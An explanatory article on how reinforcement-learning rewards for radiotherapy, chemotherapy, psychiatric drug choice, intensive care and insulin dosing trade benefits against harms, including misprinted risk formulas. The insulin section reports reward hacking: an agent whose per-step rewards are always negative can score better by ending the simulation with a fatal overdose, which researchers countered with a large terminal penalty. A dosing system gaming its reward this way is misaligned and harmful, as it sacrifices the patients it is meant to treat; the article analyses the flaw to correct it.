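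Radiotherapy involves a similar conflict, since the beam also kills healthy cells near the tumour. *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning, Tumor Growth Modeling and Outcome Modeling* (2025) simulates both kinds of cell on a grid and lets the system choose a daily dose of 1 to 4 gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. The reward is

reward = −dose/400 + (cancer cells killed − 5 × healthy cells killed)/100,000

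One healthy cell therefore counts as much as five cancer cells, and each gray carries the same penalty as killing 50 healthy cells. A 2 Gy dose that kills 3,000 cancer cells can kill up to 500 healthy ones before the reward turns negative. The ratio stays at five to one however many healthy cells have already died, even though an organ may cope with losing some of its cells and fail after losing more. The formula also treats all healthy cells alike, wherever they are.

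The formula comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Fractioning Automation* (2021) by Moreau and colleagues, who caution that rewards are particularly hard to design in radiotherapy because treatment has several objectives.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Every reward so far adds up benefits and harms, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm that the separate limits allow. *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)* multiplies them:

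reward = probability of tumour control × (1 − probability of complications)

Toxicity here is the estimated chance of a complication in healthy tissue. If a complication is certain, the reward is zero even if the treatment is sure to control the tumour. Otherwise, a higher chance of tumour control can make up for a higher chance of complications. A plan with a 60% chance of control and a 10% chance of complications scores 0.54, and one with an 80% chance of control and a 30% chance of complications scores 0.56.

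The penalty for complications now depends on the chance of tumour control. If that chance is 90%, raising the risk of complications from 10% to 50% lowers the score by 0.36. If it is only 10%, the same increase lowers the score by 0.04, and if the tumour cannot be controlled, complications do not lower it at all. This is a strange result for patients who are unlikely to be cured, since avoiding harm may be the main thing their doctors can still do for them.

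The full ARCliDS reward adds bonuses for reaching clinical goals. For lung cancer, it adds 2 points if tumour control is above 70% and complications are below 17.2%, or 1 point if control is above 50% and complications are below 50%. The multiplied score can never exceed 1, so the bonuses dominate it:

| Lung cancer plan | Tumour control | Complications | Multiplied score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
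| Just misses the control goal | 69% | 0% | 0.69 | 1 | 1.69 |
| Just meets both goals | 71% | 17% | 0.59 | 2 | 2.59 |
| Just misses the complication goal | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 1 | 1.82 |

When both goals are achievable, the 17.2% cut-off works almost like a constraint, because even certain tumour control cannot make up for crossing it. But below the cut-off, the bonus encourages harm by favouring an increase in complication risk from zero to 17% in exchange for two more percentage points of tumour control. For liver cancer, the cut-offs are 90% control and 25% complications, so the same plan can earn a different bonus depending on the type of cancer. Some patients may be unable to reach the goals, and for them the multiplication matters more.

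### Where the toxicity comes from

A simulator's toxicity equation can affect the recommended dose as much as the reward does. In the example of the patient with a tumour of 1.5, Zhao and colleagues assumed that toxicity and tumour size are equally deadly, which gave survival of 32% with the full dose and 37% with the steady dose. If a unit of toxicity raised the logarithm of the hazard by half as much as a unit of tumour, survival would be 68% with the full dose and 41% with the steady dose. The full-dose plan would then score higher whatever the penalty for death. The 2009 study assumed both the penalty, which is an openly stated value judgement, and the relative deadliness of toxicity, which is a factual claim about patients.

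These studies mostly tested robustness by varying the tumour. Alizade and Hajipour changed tumour growth by up to 50% in either direction and found that their policy still left fewer than 84 cells. The reported toxicity was 222.57 in every test, so the tests provide little evidence about patients who tolerate the drugs badly. Kidane and colleagues tried their policies on 100 virtual patients whose tumour growth and drug sensitivity varied by up to 10%, but the penalty for each unit of drug was the same for all of them. Eastman and colleagues did vary their patients' unknown characteristics and let the system adjust doses to each patient's bone marrow. However, their tumour parameters came from mice, and they say the model is not validated for human cancers.

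Some studies use data from real patients. *Reinforcement Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Fractioning Automation* describes work by Tseng and colleagues that began with 114 people treated for lung cancer. One neural network used their data to generate artificial patients, and a second learned how patients change during treatment. The dosing system then trained in this simulated environment, with a reward that balanced tumour control against complications. Such a simulator is closer to real patients than a pair of invented equations, but 114 people provide little data on the effects of doses that their doctors rarely used.

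Shiranthika (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, used offline reinforcement learning on hospital records of colon cancer. The records scored side effects on an index whose values the hospital had designed. Such an index is closer to what patients experience than a drug concentration or a cell count, but someone still has to decide how many points to give nausea or nerve damage. The thesis compared recommended doses with the doses patients had received. This can show where the system's doses differ from doctors' choices, but not whether patients would have done better on them. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (2026) still describes reinforcement learning as less mature in clinical oncology than other kinds of machine learning, and its use with patients as dependent on reliable simulators, careful off-policy evaluation and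 clinical testing focused on safety.

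## Comparing outcomes without fixing the weights

For every chemotherapy reward in the previous section, someone had to decide how many points a death or a shrinking tumour is worth. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues called the 60-point penalty for death in Zhao and colleagues' simulated trial "a rather arbitrary number" and proposed ranking courses of treatment instead of scoring them. Other researchers have kept the weights but worked out the best treatment for every possible value, and some have designed systems that return more than one acceptable treatment.

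### Ranking courses of treatment

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, give the full version of the method. It compares two six-month courses of chemotherapy for the same simulated patient:

- If the patient survives under only one course, that course is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the courses are incomparable.
- If the patient survives under both, a course is at least as good as the other when neither its highest toxicity nor its final tumour size is larger.
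- If one course has lower peak toxicity and the other leaves a smaller tumour, they are incomparable.

A numeric reward cannot leave two courses unranked in this way, because one total is always higher than the other or equal to it.

The system starts with a random policy and 1,000 simulated patients, who can receive 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 of the maximum dose each month. For each pair of doses in a given state, it simulates ten pairs of treatment courses that begin with those doses and then follow the current policy. It records a preference only if one dose wins significantly more comparisons than the other. It trains a simple statistical model for each pair of doses on these preferences, then combines the models' predictions by voting to rank all four doses. The new policy gives the top-ranked dose in each state, and the process repeats up to ten times.

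Fürnkranz and colleagues tested their learned policy on 200 new simulated patients. It had a lower death rate than random doses or any constant dose, and no random mixture of the constant doses could beat it on both average peak toxicity and average final tumour size. But they did not compare it with a policy trained on the numeric reward.

The previous section's example patient, with a tumour of 1.5 and no toxicity, had a 31.6% chance of surviving six months with the full dose until cured and a 37.1% chance with a steady dose of 0.4. In 100 independent pairs of simulations, the full dose would win about 20 times and the steady dose about 25 times. The other 55 pairs would be incomparable, 43 because the patient dies under both plans and 12 because the patient survives under both but has less tumour under one and less toxicity under the other. So the ranking slightly favours the steady dose,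 whereas the reward with a 60-point penalty for death favoured the full dose. But ten pairs would rarely be enough to detect such a small difference, so the system would usually learn nothing from them.

The ranking rule still contains value judgements. It uses only peak toxicity, so one month of severe toxicity counts the same as five. It also ranks a death after months of severe toxicity no lower than a death without it, so it does not favour limiting toxicity in patients the system cannot save.

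### Rankings compared with points

Xu, Kamra and Liu, in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the 2012 method against numeric rewards on the same model of cancer. They also developed a method of their own, in which two policies treat the same simulated patient and a stated goal determines which course is better. A neural network then learns a reward that fits these rankings. If the learned rewards for the two courses add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the first course is better is

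exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A course that leads another by one point has a 73% chance of being the better one. Both policies train on the learned reward while the network is still updating it.

| Method | Survival | Final tumour size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant dose | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| Numeric reward from the 2009 study | 18.8% | 2.28 |
| 2012 ranking method | 21.8% | 2.21 |
| +1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
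| Best weighted sum found by search | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Reward learned from ranking by survival alone | 31.5% | 0.46 |

The 2012 method saved three more patients in every 100 than the 2009 reward. This is weak evidence for ranking one above the other, because survival under the 2009 reward varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, and the two methods used different learning algorithms. A plain reward of +1 or −1 did better than both.

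The most informative comparison is between that plain reward and the reward learned from ranking by survival alone. Both express the same goal, so the gain in survival from 27.0% to 31.5% cannot come from a better trade-off between outcomes. It more likely comes from the learned reward giving the system a signal every month, while the plain one comes only at the end. Xu and colleagues checked whether the gain came from training two policies, but keeping the better of two trained on the plain reward raised survival only to 27.4%.

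The learned reward is still numerical. If the goal includes side effects, the network's totals imply an exchange rate between side effects and survival, even though nobody chose that rate or can read it from a formula.

When Xu and colleagues left pairs of incomparable courses out of training, only about a fifth of the pairs remained, and the network predicted strong preferences between courses that the goal did not rank. When they instead gave each course in such a pair a 50% chance of being better, survival rose above 30%. Treating incomparable courses as equally good works when survival is the only goal, because two deaths or two survivals are equal under that goal, but it is harder to justify with several outcomes. Suppose course A has less toxicity and a smaller tumour than course B, and course C is incomparable with both. If C is as good as both A and B, then A and B must be equally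 good, but A is better.

### The cost of putting survival first

Suppose 80.1% of patients survive with one treatment and 80.0% with another, but 90% suffer serious toxicity with the first and 10% with the second. Per 1,000 patients, the first treatment saves one more life and causes 800 more cases of serious toxicity. A rule that compares survival first, and considers toxicity only to break exact ties, would choose the first treatment even if it saved only one more life per million patients. Survival estimates from data almost never tie exactly, so in practice this rule gives toxicity no more weight than the AI Clinician's reward does.

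The 2012 method avoids this extreme because it compares individual treatment courses in pairs, putting survival first within each pair, and then counts wins. Suppose dose A saves 99% of patients and dose B saves 98%, and B's survivors always have slightly less toxicity and the same tumour size. In about 97% of pairs the patient survives under both doses, and B wins all of these. The method therefore ranks B higher, although one more patient in every 100 dies, and it would do so even if the difference in toxicity were too small for a patient to notice.

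Ignoring small differences in survival seems a natural compromise, but it can leave no best treatment. Suppose that differences below two percentage points count as ties, and that fewer side effects break a tie:

| Treatment | Survival | Serious toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% |
| B | 81.5% | 20% |
| C | 83% | 30% |

Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle in which outcome A beats B and B beats C, both on toxicity, but C beats A on survival. A weighted sum cannot produce such a cycle, which is one argument for accepting the fixed trade-off it imposes between survival and toxicity.

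### The best treatment for every weight

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, keep the weighted sum but leave the weight open:

reward = (1 − δ) × first outcome + δ × second outcome

Their method finds the best treatment for every δ from 0 to 1. Their small example has four treatments. If the outcomes are symptom relief and freedom from side effects, with higher numbers better for both, the results are:

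| Treatment | Symptom relief | Freedom from side effects | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

Treatment A scores 0.8 − 0.6δ and B scores 0.5 + 0.1δ, so the better choice switches from A to B at δ ≈ 0.43. Moving from A to B gives up 0.3 points of relief for 0.4 points of freedom from side effects. This is worthwhile for a patient who values a point of freedom from side effects at more than 0.75 points of relief. Moving from B to C is worthwhile only for a patient who values it at more than 3 points of relief. Treatment D is worse than B on both outcomes.

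With several stages of treatment, the method starts at the last one, where every treatment's score is a straight line in δ, and finds where the best lines cross. It then works backwards, averaging over the states a patient might reach and looking for new crossings at each stage. In simulated trials with 1,290 patients, three stages and three treatments, the theoretical limit was about 15 million crossings, but the program typically needed about 3,200 and took around six seconds.

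In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) applied the approach to CATIE, an 18-month trial of schizophrenia drugs, many of which cause weight gain. Among patients with moderate or severe symptoms who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, olanzapine was best if only symptoms counted and ziprasidone if only weight counted. Risperidone was best for some preferences in between, and quetiapine was never best. Among patients whose first drug had not worked, clozapine was best except for those with a strong preference for controlling their weight.

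Clinicians can also phrase a switching point as a question for a patient. *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, a poster by the same team, gives the example of a treatment for people willing to give up to seven points of symptom relief to gain one point in daily functioning.

### Why a weighted sum misses some treatments

We can add a treatment E to the example, with scores of 0.6 for symptom relief and 0.4 for freedom from side effects. It causes fewer side effects than A and relieves symptoms better than B. No other treatment matches it on both measures, so it is on the Pareto frontier, but no value of δ makes it the best choice.

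The reason is that a mixture of A and B does better than E. If half of patients receive each, the averages are 0.65 for relief and 0.4 for freedom from side effects, which is better than E on relief and equal on side effects. The mixture therefore scores at least as high as E at every weight. Its score is the average of A's and B's, so at least one of them must score as high as the mixture, and so at least as high as E. On a graph with the two outcomes as axes, E lies in a dent in the frontier. Maximizing a weighted sum can select only the treatments that a rubber band stretched around the points would touch.

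A hospital that cares only about average outcomes loses nothing by ignoring E, but each patient receives either A or B, not their average. A patient who needs at least 0.55 points of relief and otherwise wants the fewest side effects would choose E, and no weight in a linear reward can express that preference.

Finding the best treatment for every weighting can therefore miss reasonable treatments. For the first phase of CATIE, Lizotte and colleagues report that perphenazine and quetiapine were not best under any weighting of symptoms and body weight. That alone does not show that another drug was better on both outcomes.

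### Returning more than one treatment

Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, object that a linear trade-off may not describe what patients want. They ask clinicians only how large a difference in each outcome would matter. Given two options, their method recommends one alone if it is meaningfully better on at least one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. Otherwise it returns both, and the doctor and patient choose.

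They also used the CATIE data, counting a difference of five percentile points in symptoms or weight as meaningful. For the 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, they compared olanzapine with the other drugs as a group. For a patient with median scores, olanzapine improved symptoms by about 6.5 points and worsened weight by about 8. Both differences exceed five, so the method returned both options, as it did for every patient in this group.

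Clinicians can set each threshold without thinking about the other outcome, which is easier than deciding how much of one to trade for the other. But the thresholds still affect who gets which advice. If a meaningful difference in symptoms were seven points instead of five, olanzapine's benefit for the median patient would no longer count but its effect on weight still would, so the method would recommend against the drug.

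The method ignores how far a difference exceeds the threshold. Among 56 patients whose first drug had not worked, clozapine improved symptoms by about 19 points and worsened weight by about 2, so the method recommended clozapine alone for most patients. For the leanest quarter, the predicted effect on weight reached five points, and the method returned both options. Yet clozapine would still be the better choice for anyone who values a point of weight at less than about 3.7 points of symptoms. The change in recommendation also depends on an effect on weight that was not statistically significant.

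Treatment in several stages adds another uncertainty, because the value of today's drug depends on what the doctor and patient choose later. Laber and colleagues considered 61,659 possible rules for the second phase of CATIE and kept any first drug that would be reasonable under at least one of them. For their example patient, this left both perphenazine and the group of four newer drugs. The analysis by Lizotte and colleagues had ruled out perphenazine, although it compared the newer drugs individually. Keeping every defensible option preserves the patient's choice, but when treatment has many stages, the first recommendation may rule out few options.

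In a simulation, a fixed weight could lead to poor results when patients had different preferences. When the two outcomes favoured different treatments for 80% of patients, a weighting that was slightly wrong for a patient could do almost as badly as always choosing the worst treatment in the recommended set. Doctors who chose the best treatment in the set 75% of the time did about equally well whatever the patient's preference. When 80% of patients had one clearly best treatment, even choosing the worst treatment in the set gave better results than choosing correctly from all treatments 75% of the time. The 75% figure is an assumption, and doctors who misjudge what their patients want would do worse.

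### Adjustable weights in intensive care

*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) tested systems that take the weights as an input, so a doctor could change priorities without retraining the system. The objectives were survival and a shorter stay, and the data came from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston intensive care database.

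They compared three adjustable systems with three fixed ones. One adjustable system, PEDA DT, uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict treatments from a patient's history and the chosen weights. The other two are versions of CPQL, which estimates the value of each treatment. Among the fixed systems, behaviour cloning imitates the doctors, while CQL and DDQN learn from a reward that weights the two objectives equally. CQL also lowers its estimates for treatments that are rare in the records.

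Bansal and Sharma scored each system by weighted importance sampling (WIS) and by fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which learns a model of future reward instead of reweighting past patients:

| System | WIS, survival weight 0 | WIS, 0.5 | WIS, 1 | FQE, survival weight 0 | FQE, 0.5 | FQE, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA DT (adjustable) | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.913 | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.529 |
| Conditioned CPQL (adjustable) | 0.911 | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.259 | 0.323 | 0.352 |
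| Adaptive CPQL (adjustable) | 0.912 | 0.874 | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.255 | 0.325 |
| Behaviour cloning (fixed) | 0.904 | 0.475 | 0.045 | 0.601 | 0.565 | 0.529 |
| CQL (fixed) | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.590 | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| DDQN (fixed) | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that PEDA DT is more flexible than the fixed systems. With equal weights, it ranks first by FQE but narrowly second to CQL by WIS. When only survival counts, it ranks first by WIS, but by FQE it ranks below the fixed system DDQN and level with imitating the doctors. That WIS result is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval 0.621 wide, compared with 0.015 when only length of stay counts.

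The constant WIS scores for CQL and DDQN are suspicious too. As the weight changes, a fixed policy's score should move in a straight line from its score for length of stay to its score for survival. A constant score means that, for both systems, these two scores are identical to three decimal places. That would be a strange coincidence if the estimates drew on many patients, so a few records may determine the estimates almost entirely.

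The benchmark also reports a weighted total for each system, without separate figures for deaths and days in intensive care, and it doesn't give the scale of either reward. A doctor who raised the survival weight from 0.5 to 0.7 could not tell how many lives the change might save or how many days in intensive care it would add. An early death would also earn the reward for a short stay, unless that reward excludes patients who die.

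### Leaving the choice to doctor and patient

None of these methods removes the need to weigh outcomes. When a method offers two acceptable drugs for schizophrenia, the doctor and patient still have to decide how much weight gain to accept for fewer symptoms. If the designer found that tradeoff too hard to set, they may find it no easier in a short appointment.

Lizotte and colleagues reply that people often don't need to state an exact preference. In the four-treatment example, every δ between 0.43 and 0.75 leads to treatment B, so a patient whose preference is clearly in that range doesn't need to be more exact. Near 0.43, A and B score about the same, and the patient can choose between them by cost or dosing schedule. With a fixed reward, the designer has already chosen the trade-off for every patient, and the doctor sees only the recommended dose. Showing the range for each treatment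 makes the trade-off visible and lets two patients with the same symptoms choose differently.

Sharma, Gottesman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* that experts can often give a reasonable range of trade-offs even when they cannot choose a single one. They also show that adding adjustable weights to an existing system may not be enough, because a simplified disease model that performs well for one set of weights may leave out what matters under another, which can lead to poor plans. They therefore train the model on the whole range of weights from the start.

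This works best for decisions like those in CATIE, which come up every few months and involve a patient who can discuss them. People with diabetes can also agree on individual glucose goals with their doctors. A patient in septic shock is often unconscious, and the systems for sepsis recommend a new dose every one to four hours. Nobody can reconsider the value of a toe or a kidney that often, so the hospital would have to set default weights in advance, perhaps using surveys of patients. Most patients would get those defaults, though the family could still ask what they were and have the doctor change them.

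## Insulin dosing and the price of low blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin of their own, so they inject it or wear a pump, and any dose can leave their blood glucose too high or too low. Low glucose is the more urgent danger. The brain runs mainly on glucose and stores almost none, so a steep fall can cause confusion within minutes, followed by seizures, coma and sometimes death. High glucose usually does its harm over years. (A severe lack of insulin is an exception, because acids then build up in the blood and can kill within days.)

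Injected insulin cannot be removed, and it keeps lowering glucose for hours. A dose that suits a large meal becomes dangerous if the person doesn't eat the meal. Eating sugar reverses low blood sugar, but only if the person is awake and notices the drop.

An artificial pancreas has a sensor that reads glucose every few minutes, a program that chooses insulin doses and a pump that delivers them. The reward can score every reading against the usual target of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), so its designer has to decide how bad a reading of 60 is compared with one of 240. Most researchers train and test their systems on the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal tests. A few learned insulin policies have reached trials in people.

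### Two risk curves

Many insulin rewards use a risk curve that Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia introduced in 1997. The review *Diabetes Technology* gives its constants, and *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing*, also from Virginia, gives the full formula:

risk = 10 × [1.509 × (ln(glucose)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The part in round brackets is zero at a glucose of 112.5 mg/dL, negative below it and positive above it. Squaring it makes the risk rise as glucose moves away from 112.5 in either direction. The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale, where a few mg/dL matter a great deal, and compresses the high end. *Diabetes Technology* describes 112.5 as the point of zero risk for someone with diabetes and cautions that a healthy fasting level would be under 100.

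A reading of 70 has a risk of 7.8 on this curve and a reading of 180 has a risk of 7.7. *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* also describes the two as equivalent. They match because Kovatchev's team chose constants that give the two ends of the target range matching risks. The constants do the same for the ends of the whole scale, 20 and 600, which both have a risk of 100. They aren't based on counts of how many people die or go blind at each glucose level.

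A later curve, published in 2007 by Lalo Magni and colleagues, including Kovatchev, has the same form but different constants:

risk = 10 × [3.5506 × (ln(glucose)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

Magni's curve has its ideal at about 139 mg/dL and assigns a risk of 25 to readings of both 70 and 280. The choice of curve considerably changes how heavily low blood sugar is penalized. An hour at 50 counts as much as about three hours at 180 on Kovatchev's curve, and as much as 16 hours at 180 on Magni's.

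Patek, Breton, Kovatchev and their colleagues in Virginia describe the clinical judgement behind such curves. If the nominal level is 110, a reading 40 points lower is a significant risk, while one 40 points higher is no major concern. On both curves 70 is worse than 150, but it is a little under three times as bad on Kovatchev's and about 80 times as bad on Magni's.

### Misprints that matter and misprints that don't

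These formulas are worth checking before copying them from later papers, because some versions contain a misprint. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) use Magni's curve and say that its constants give a risk of 25 at both 70 and 280. But they print the multiplier as 3.35506 instead of 3.5506, which gives about 22 at both levels. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* has the same error. It doesn't affect the trade-off, because it reduces every risk by the same proportion.

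A misplaced bracket in the same formula is much more serious. Fox and colleagues print it so that the multiplier applies only to the logarithm, before 3.7932 is subtracted. As printed, the formula gives the lowest risk at a glucose of about 3 mg/dL, which no one could survive, and the risk rises steadily as glucose increases from there. A system that learned from it would try to push glucose as low as possible. Their own system evidently did not use the misprinted version, since they report typical risks between 4 and 9, while that version gives more than 380 at every glucose level their sensor can report.

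*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) prints the right multiplier and brackets but omits the minus sign that turns a risk into a reward. The rewards it reports are negative, so this too looks like a printing error.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (Yamagata, O'Kane and colleagues, 2020) gives Kovatchev's curve a multiplier of 15.09. It should be 10 × 1.509², or 22.77. The error makes no difference when the curve is the whole reward, but if a designer added a fixed penalty for a severe low, that penalty would count for about 50% more relative to the curve than it would with the correct multiplier.

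Magni, Raimondo and colleagues use another unfamiliar set of constants, 24.7159, 0.3043 and 1.6156, in *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes* (2008). These are not a mistake, because they reproduce the paper's stated risk of about 10 at a glucose of 190. They give a third curve, which has its ideal at 126 and assigns the same risk to readings of 70 and 240.

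### A reward in straight lines

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built their reward from straight lines instead. Their system adjusts basal insulin, the steady background supply, every five minutes, while a standard calculator sets the doses for meals. The reward depends on the next glucose reading:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Reward |
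|---|---|
| 90 to 140 | +1 |
| 70 to 90, or 140 to 180 | +0.1 |
| 180 to 300 | −0.4 − (glucose − 180)/200 |
| 30 to 70 | −0.6 − (70 − glucose)/100 |
| Below 30 or above 300 | −1 |

Glucose readings of 60 and 240 both score −0.7. Readings of 30 and 300 both score −1, which is harder to defend. A reading of 30 is an emergency, whereas many people with diabetes have reached 300 after a large meal.

Zhu and colleagues tried four versions of the reward and kept the one that produced the most time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The version before the final one penalized a reading of 60 as much as a reading of 210. The final version adjusted the slopes so that 60 was penalized as much as 240, which made the penalty for a mild low heavier, and time in range rose from 86% to 93% in the training simulation. Zhu and colleagues also wanted to reduce lows, but the score they report for each version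 is time in range, which counts a minute at 50 the same as a minute at 190. That score therefore can't show whether 240 is a better match for 60 than 210 is.

The discount factor further reduces the penalty for low blood sugar. It is 0.9 for each five-minute step, so a reading an hour away counts 28% as much as the next one, and a reading two hours away counts 8% as much. This matters because insulin often corrects high blood sugar first and causes low blood sugar later. When the dose is chosen, a fall to 30 two hours later subtracts only 0.08 points. A rule outside the reward gives some protection by suspending basal insulin whenever glucose is below 80.

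The system still did well in simulation. Compared with a pump that only suspends insulin when glucose is low, it raised time in range from 77.6% to 80.9% in ten virtual adults and cut time below 70 from 2.9% to 2.1%. In ten virtual adolescents, time in range rose from 55.5% to 65.9% and time below 70 fell from 6.9% to 5.5%, although the second change was not statistically significant. A version that could also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, improved the adolescents' results to 78.8% in range and 2.6% below 70. Some of the conflict between preventing highs and preventing lows therefore arises because insulin can only lower glucose.

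### Ending the simulation to stop the losses

Fox and colleagues used the negative of Magni's risk as their reward, so each five-minute step subtracts points unless glucose is exactly at the ideal level. A simulated run ended if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. Because the reward is never positive, a system can reduce its total penalty by ending the run early, and the quickest way to do that is to give the simulated patient a fatal overdose of insulin.

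If a half-trained system leaves a patient's glucose at 400, where the risk is 56 points per step, future rewards total about −5,600 with their discount factor of 0.99. If the system instead gives an overdose that ends the run in two hours, with an average risk of 50 points per step on the way down, the total is only about −1,070, so killing the patient scores better than leaving glucose high. Chen and colleagues' sepsis reward, which subtracts the organ-failure score at every step, can favour early death for the same reason.

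To prevent this, Fox and colleagues subtracted 100,000 points for a run that ended at a dangerous glucose level. The overdose in the example then scores about −80,000. The penalty is large enough to remove the incentive, because the risk between 10 and 1,000 mg/dL never exceeds about 400 points per step, and a patient who stayed at the worst level forever would lose only about 40,000 points after discounting. In six of the virtual patients, the penalty reduced the share of ten-day runs with a catastrophic low, defined as glucose below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% to 0.2%.

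The 100,000-point penalty corrects for the fact that the simulation stops counting when the patient dies. Any number well above 40,000 would have removed the incentive, so the penalty is not an estimate of how bad death is compared with high glucose.

Fox and colleagues dropped the penalty when they adapted a trained system to a new patient, and added 100 points to every step. This makes rewards positive whenever glucose is between about 36 and 573, so longer runs earn more. The vasopressin study's hourly point for survival also favored longer records, but those records ended when patients recovered, so faster recovery earned fewer points. In the insulin study, a run ends early only in catastrophe, so the added points encourage the system to avoid it.

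### Fewer lows, slightly more highs

Fox and colleagues compared their system with a PID controller, the kind most commercial systems use. It sets the dose from how far glucose is from a target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. They tested both on 30 virtual patients, with and without information about meals. The figures are medians over ten-day runs, except for the last column:

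| Controller | Time at 70 to 180 | Time below 70 | Time above 180 | Runs with a catastrophic low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% | 0.12% |
| Learned | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 0.07% |
| PID, with meal information | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% | 0.00% |
| Learned, with meal information | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.00% |

Learning barely changed time in range. It mainly reduced the time spent with low blood sugar and increased the time spent with high blood sugar. With meal information, the typical run had about 47 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL and 52 more minutes above 180 mg/dL. This is a good trade according to Magni's curve, which the researchers also used to tune the PID controller. Someone already losing their sight to diabetes might give more weight to avoiding highs.

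The abstract makes the result sound better than the table does. It reports that total time below 70 fell from 4,610 days to 6, over what amounts to 90,000 simulated days. But in the table, even the best learned system that could work outside a simulator spent at least 0.9% of its time below 70 in a quarter of its runs. That adds up to roughly 200 days below 70 in those runs alone.

The rule for choosing which version of the system to keep improved safety even more than the penalty for ending a run. Performance varied widely during training, and when Fox and colleagues used the last version, almost half of the test runs ended in a catastrophic low. When they chose the version with the lowest average risk on separate validation runs, nearly a fifth did. The failure rate dropped to 0.07% when they first discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 in validation, then chose the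 one with the lowest risk from the rest. Average risk alone was not enough, even with a curve that penalises lows heavily, because a few catastrophic lows barely change an average over thousands of ordinary readings.

### Newer rewards, same disagreement

Six years later, Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GUIDE* that reward design for type 1 diabetes still lacked a standard. Their system advises people who already use automated pumps on when to take extra insulin or eat a snack. A glucose reading of 125 mg/dL earns the maximum of 100 points, and the reward falls to zero at 70 and 180. Each mg/dL below 70 subtracts 7 points, and each mg/dL above 180 subtracts 2. A reading of 60 therefore loses 70 points, the same as a reading of 215.

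The rewards now in use or in print imply quite different prices:

| Reward | Best glucose | Counts the same as 60 | Counts the same as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovatchev's curve | 112.5 | 210 | 250 |
| Magni's curve, 2007 | 139 | 329 | 400 |
| Magni's curve, 2008 | 126 | 290 | 367 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 90 to 140 | 240 | 260 |
| Khamesian and colleagues | 125 | 215 | 250 |

Khamesian and colleagues also add points for factors such as meal timing, sleep and repeated advice. They intend glucose to dominate the reward, but an hour at the ideal glucose level of 125 earns 1,200 points, while the coefficient for repeated actions is 1,000 and those for insulin go up to 2,000. Caps limit each term, but the list of reward settings omits them, so readers can't check whether glucose does dominate.

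The system was tested on glucose models trained on records from 25 adults. The best version kept glucose in range 85.5% of the time, and every learned version kept it below 70 mg/dL for less than 1% of the time. Choosing actions at random kept glucose in range 61.8% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 5.9% of the time, so some of the success comes from how easy the simulated patients' glucose is to control. The simulation also assumes that people follow every piece of advice.

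Another recent reward, from *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026), combines a curve with a fixed penalty. Each five-minute step earns 10 × (100 − risk) points, with risk taken from Kovatchev's curve, but a step where glucose falls to 39 or below earns −15,000. A perfect step earns 1,000 points, so 75 minutes of perfect glucose would cancel the penalty. Ignoring discounting, one reading of 39 lowers the total reward as much as spending about 17 hours at 180 instead of 112.5. That trade-off may be reasonable, but readers can't work it out from the size of the penalty alone.

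### Limiting the chance of more lows

In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a 2017 preprint that led to a 2019 paper in *Science*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues avoid setting a penalty for low blood sugar in this way. They argue that balancing a goal against a penalty takes expertise or extra data analysis that an algorithm's user may not have. They would instead let the user define an unwanted outcome and limit the probability that the algorithm makes it more common. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

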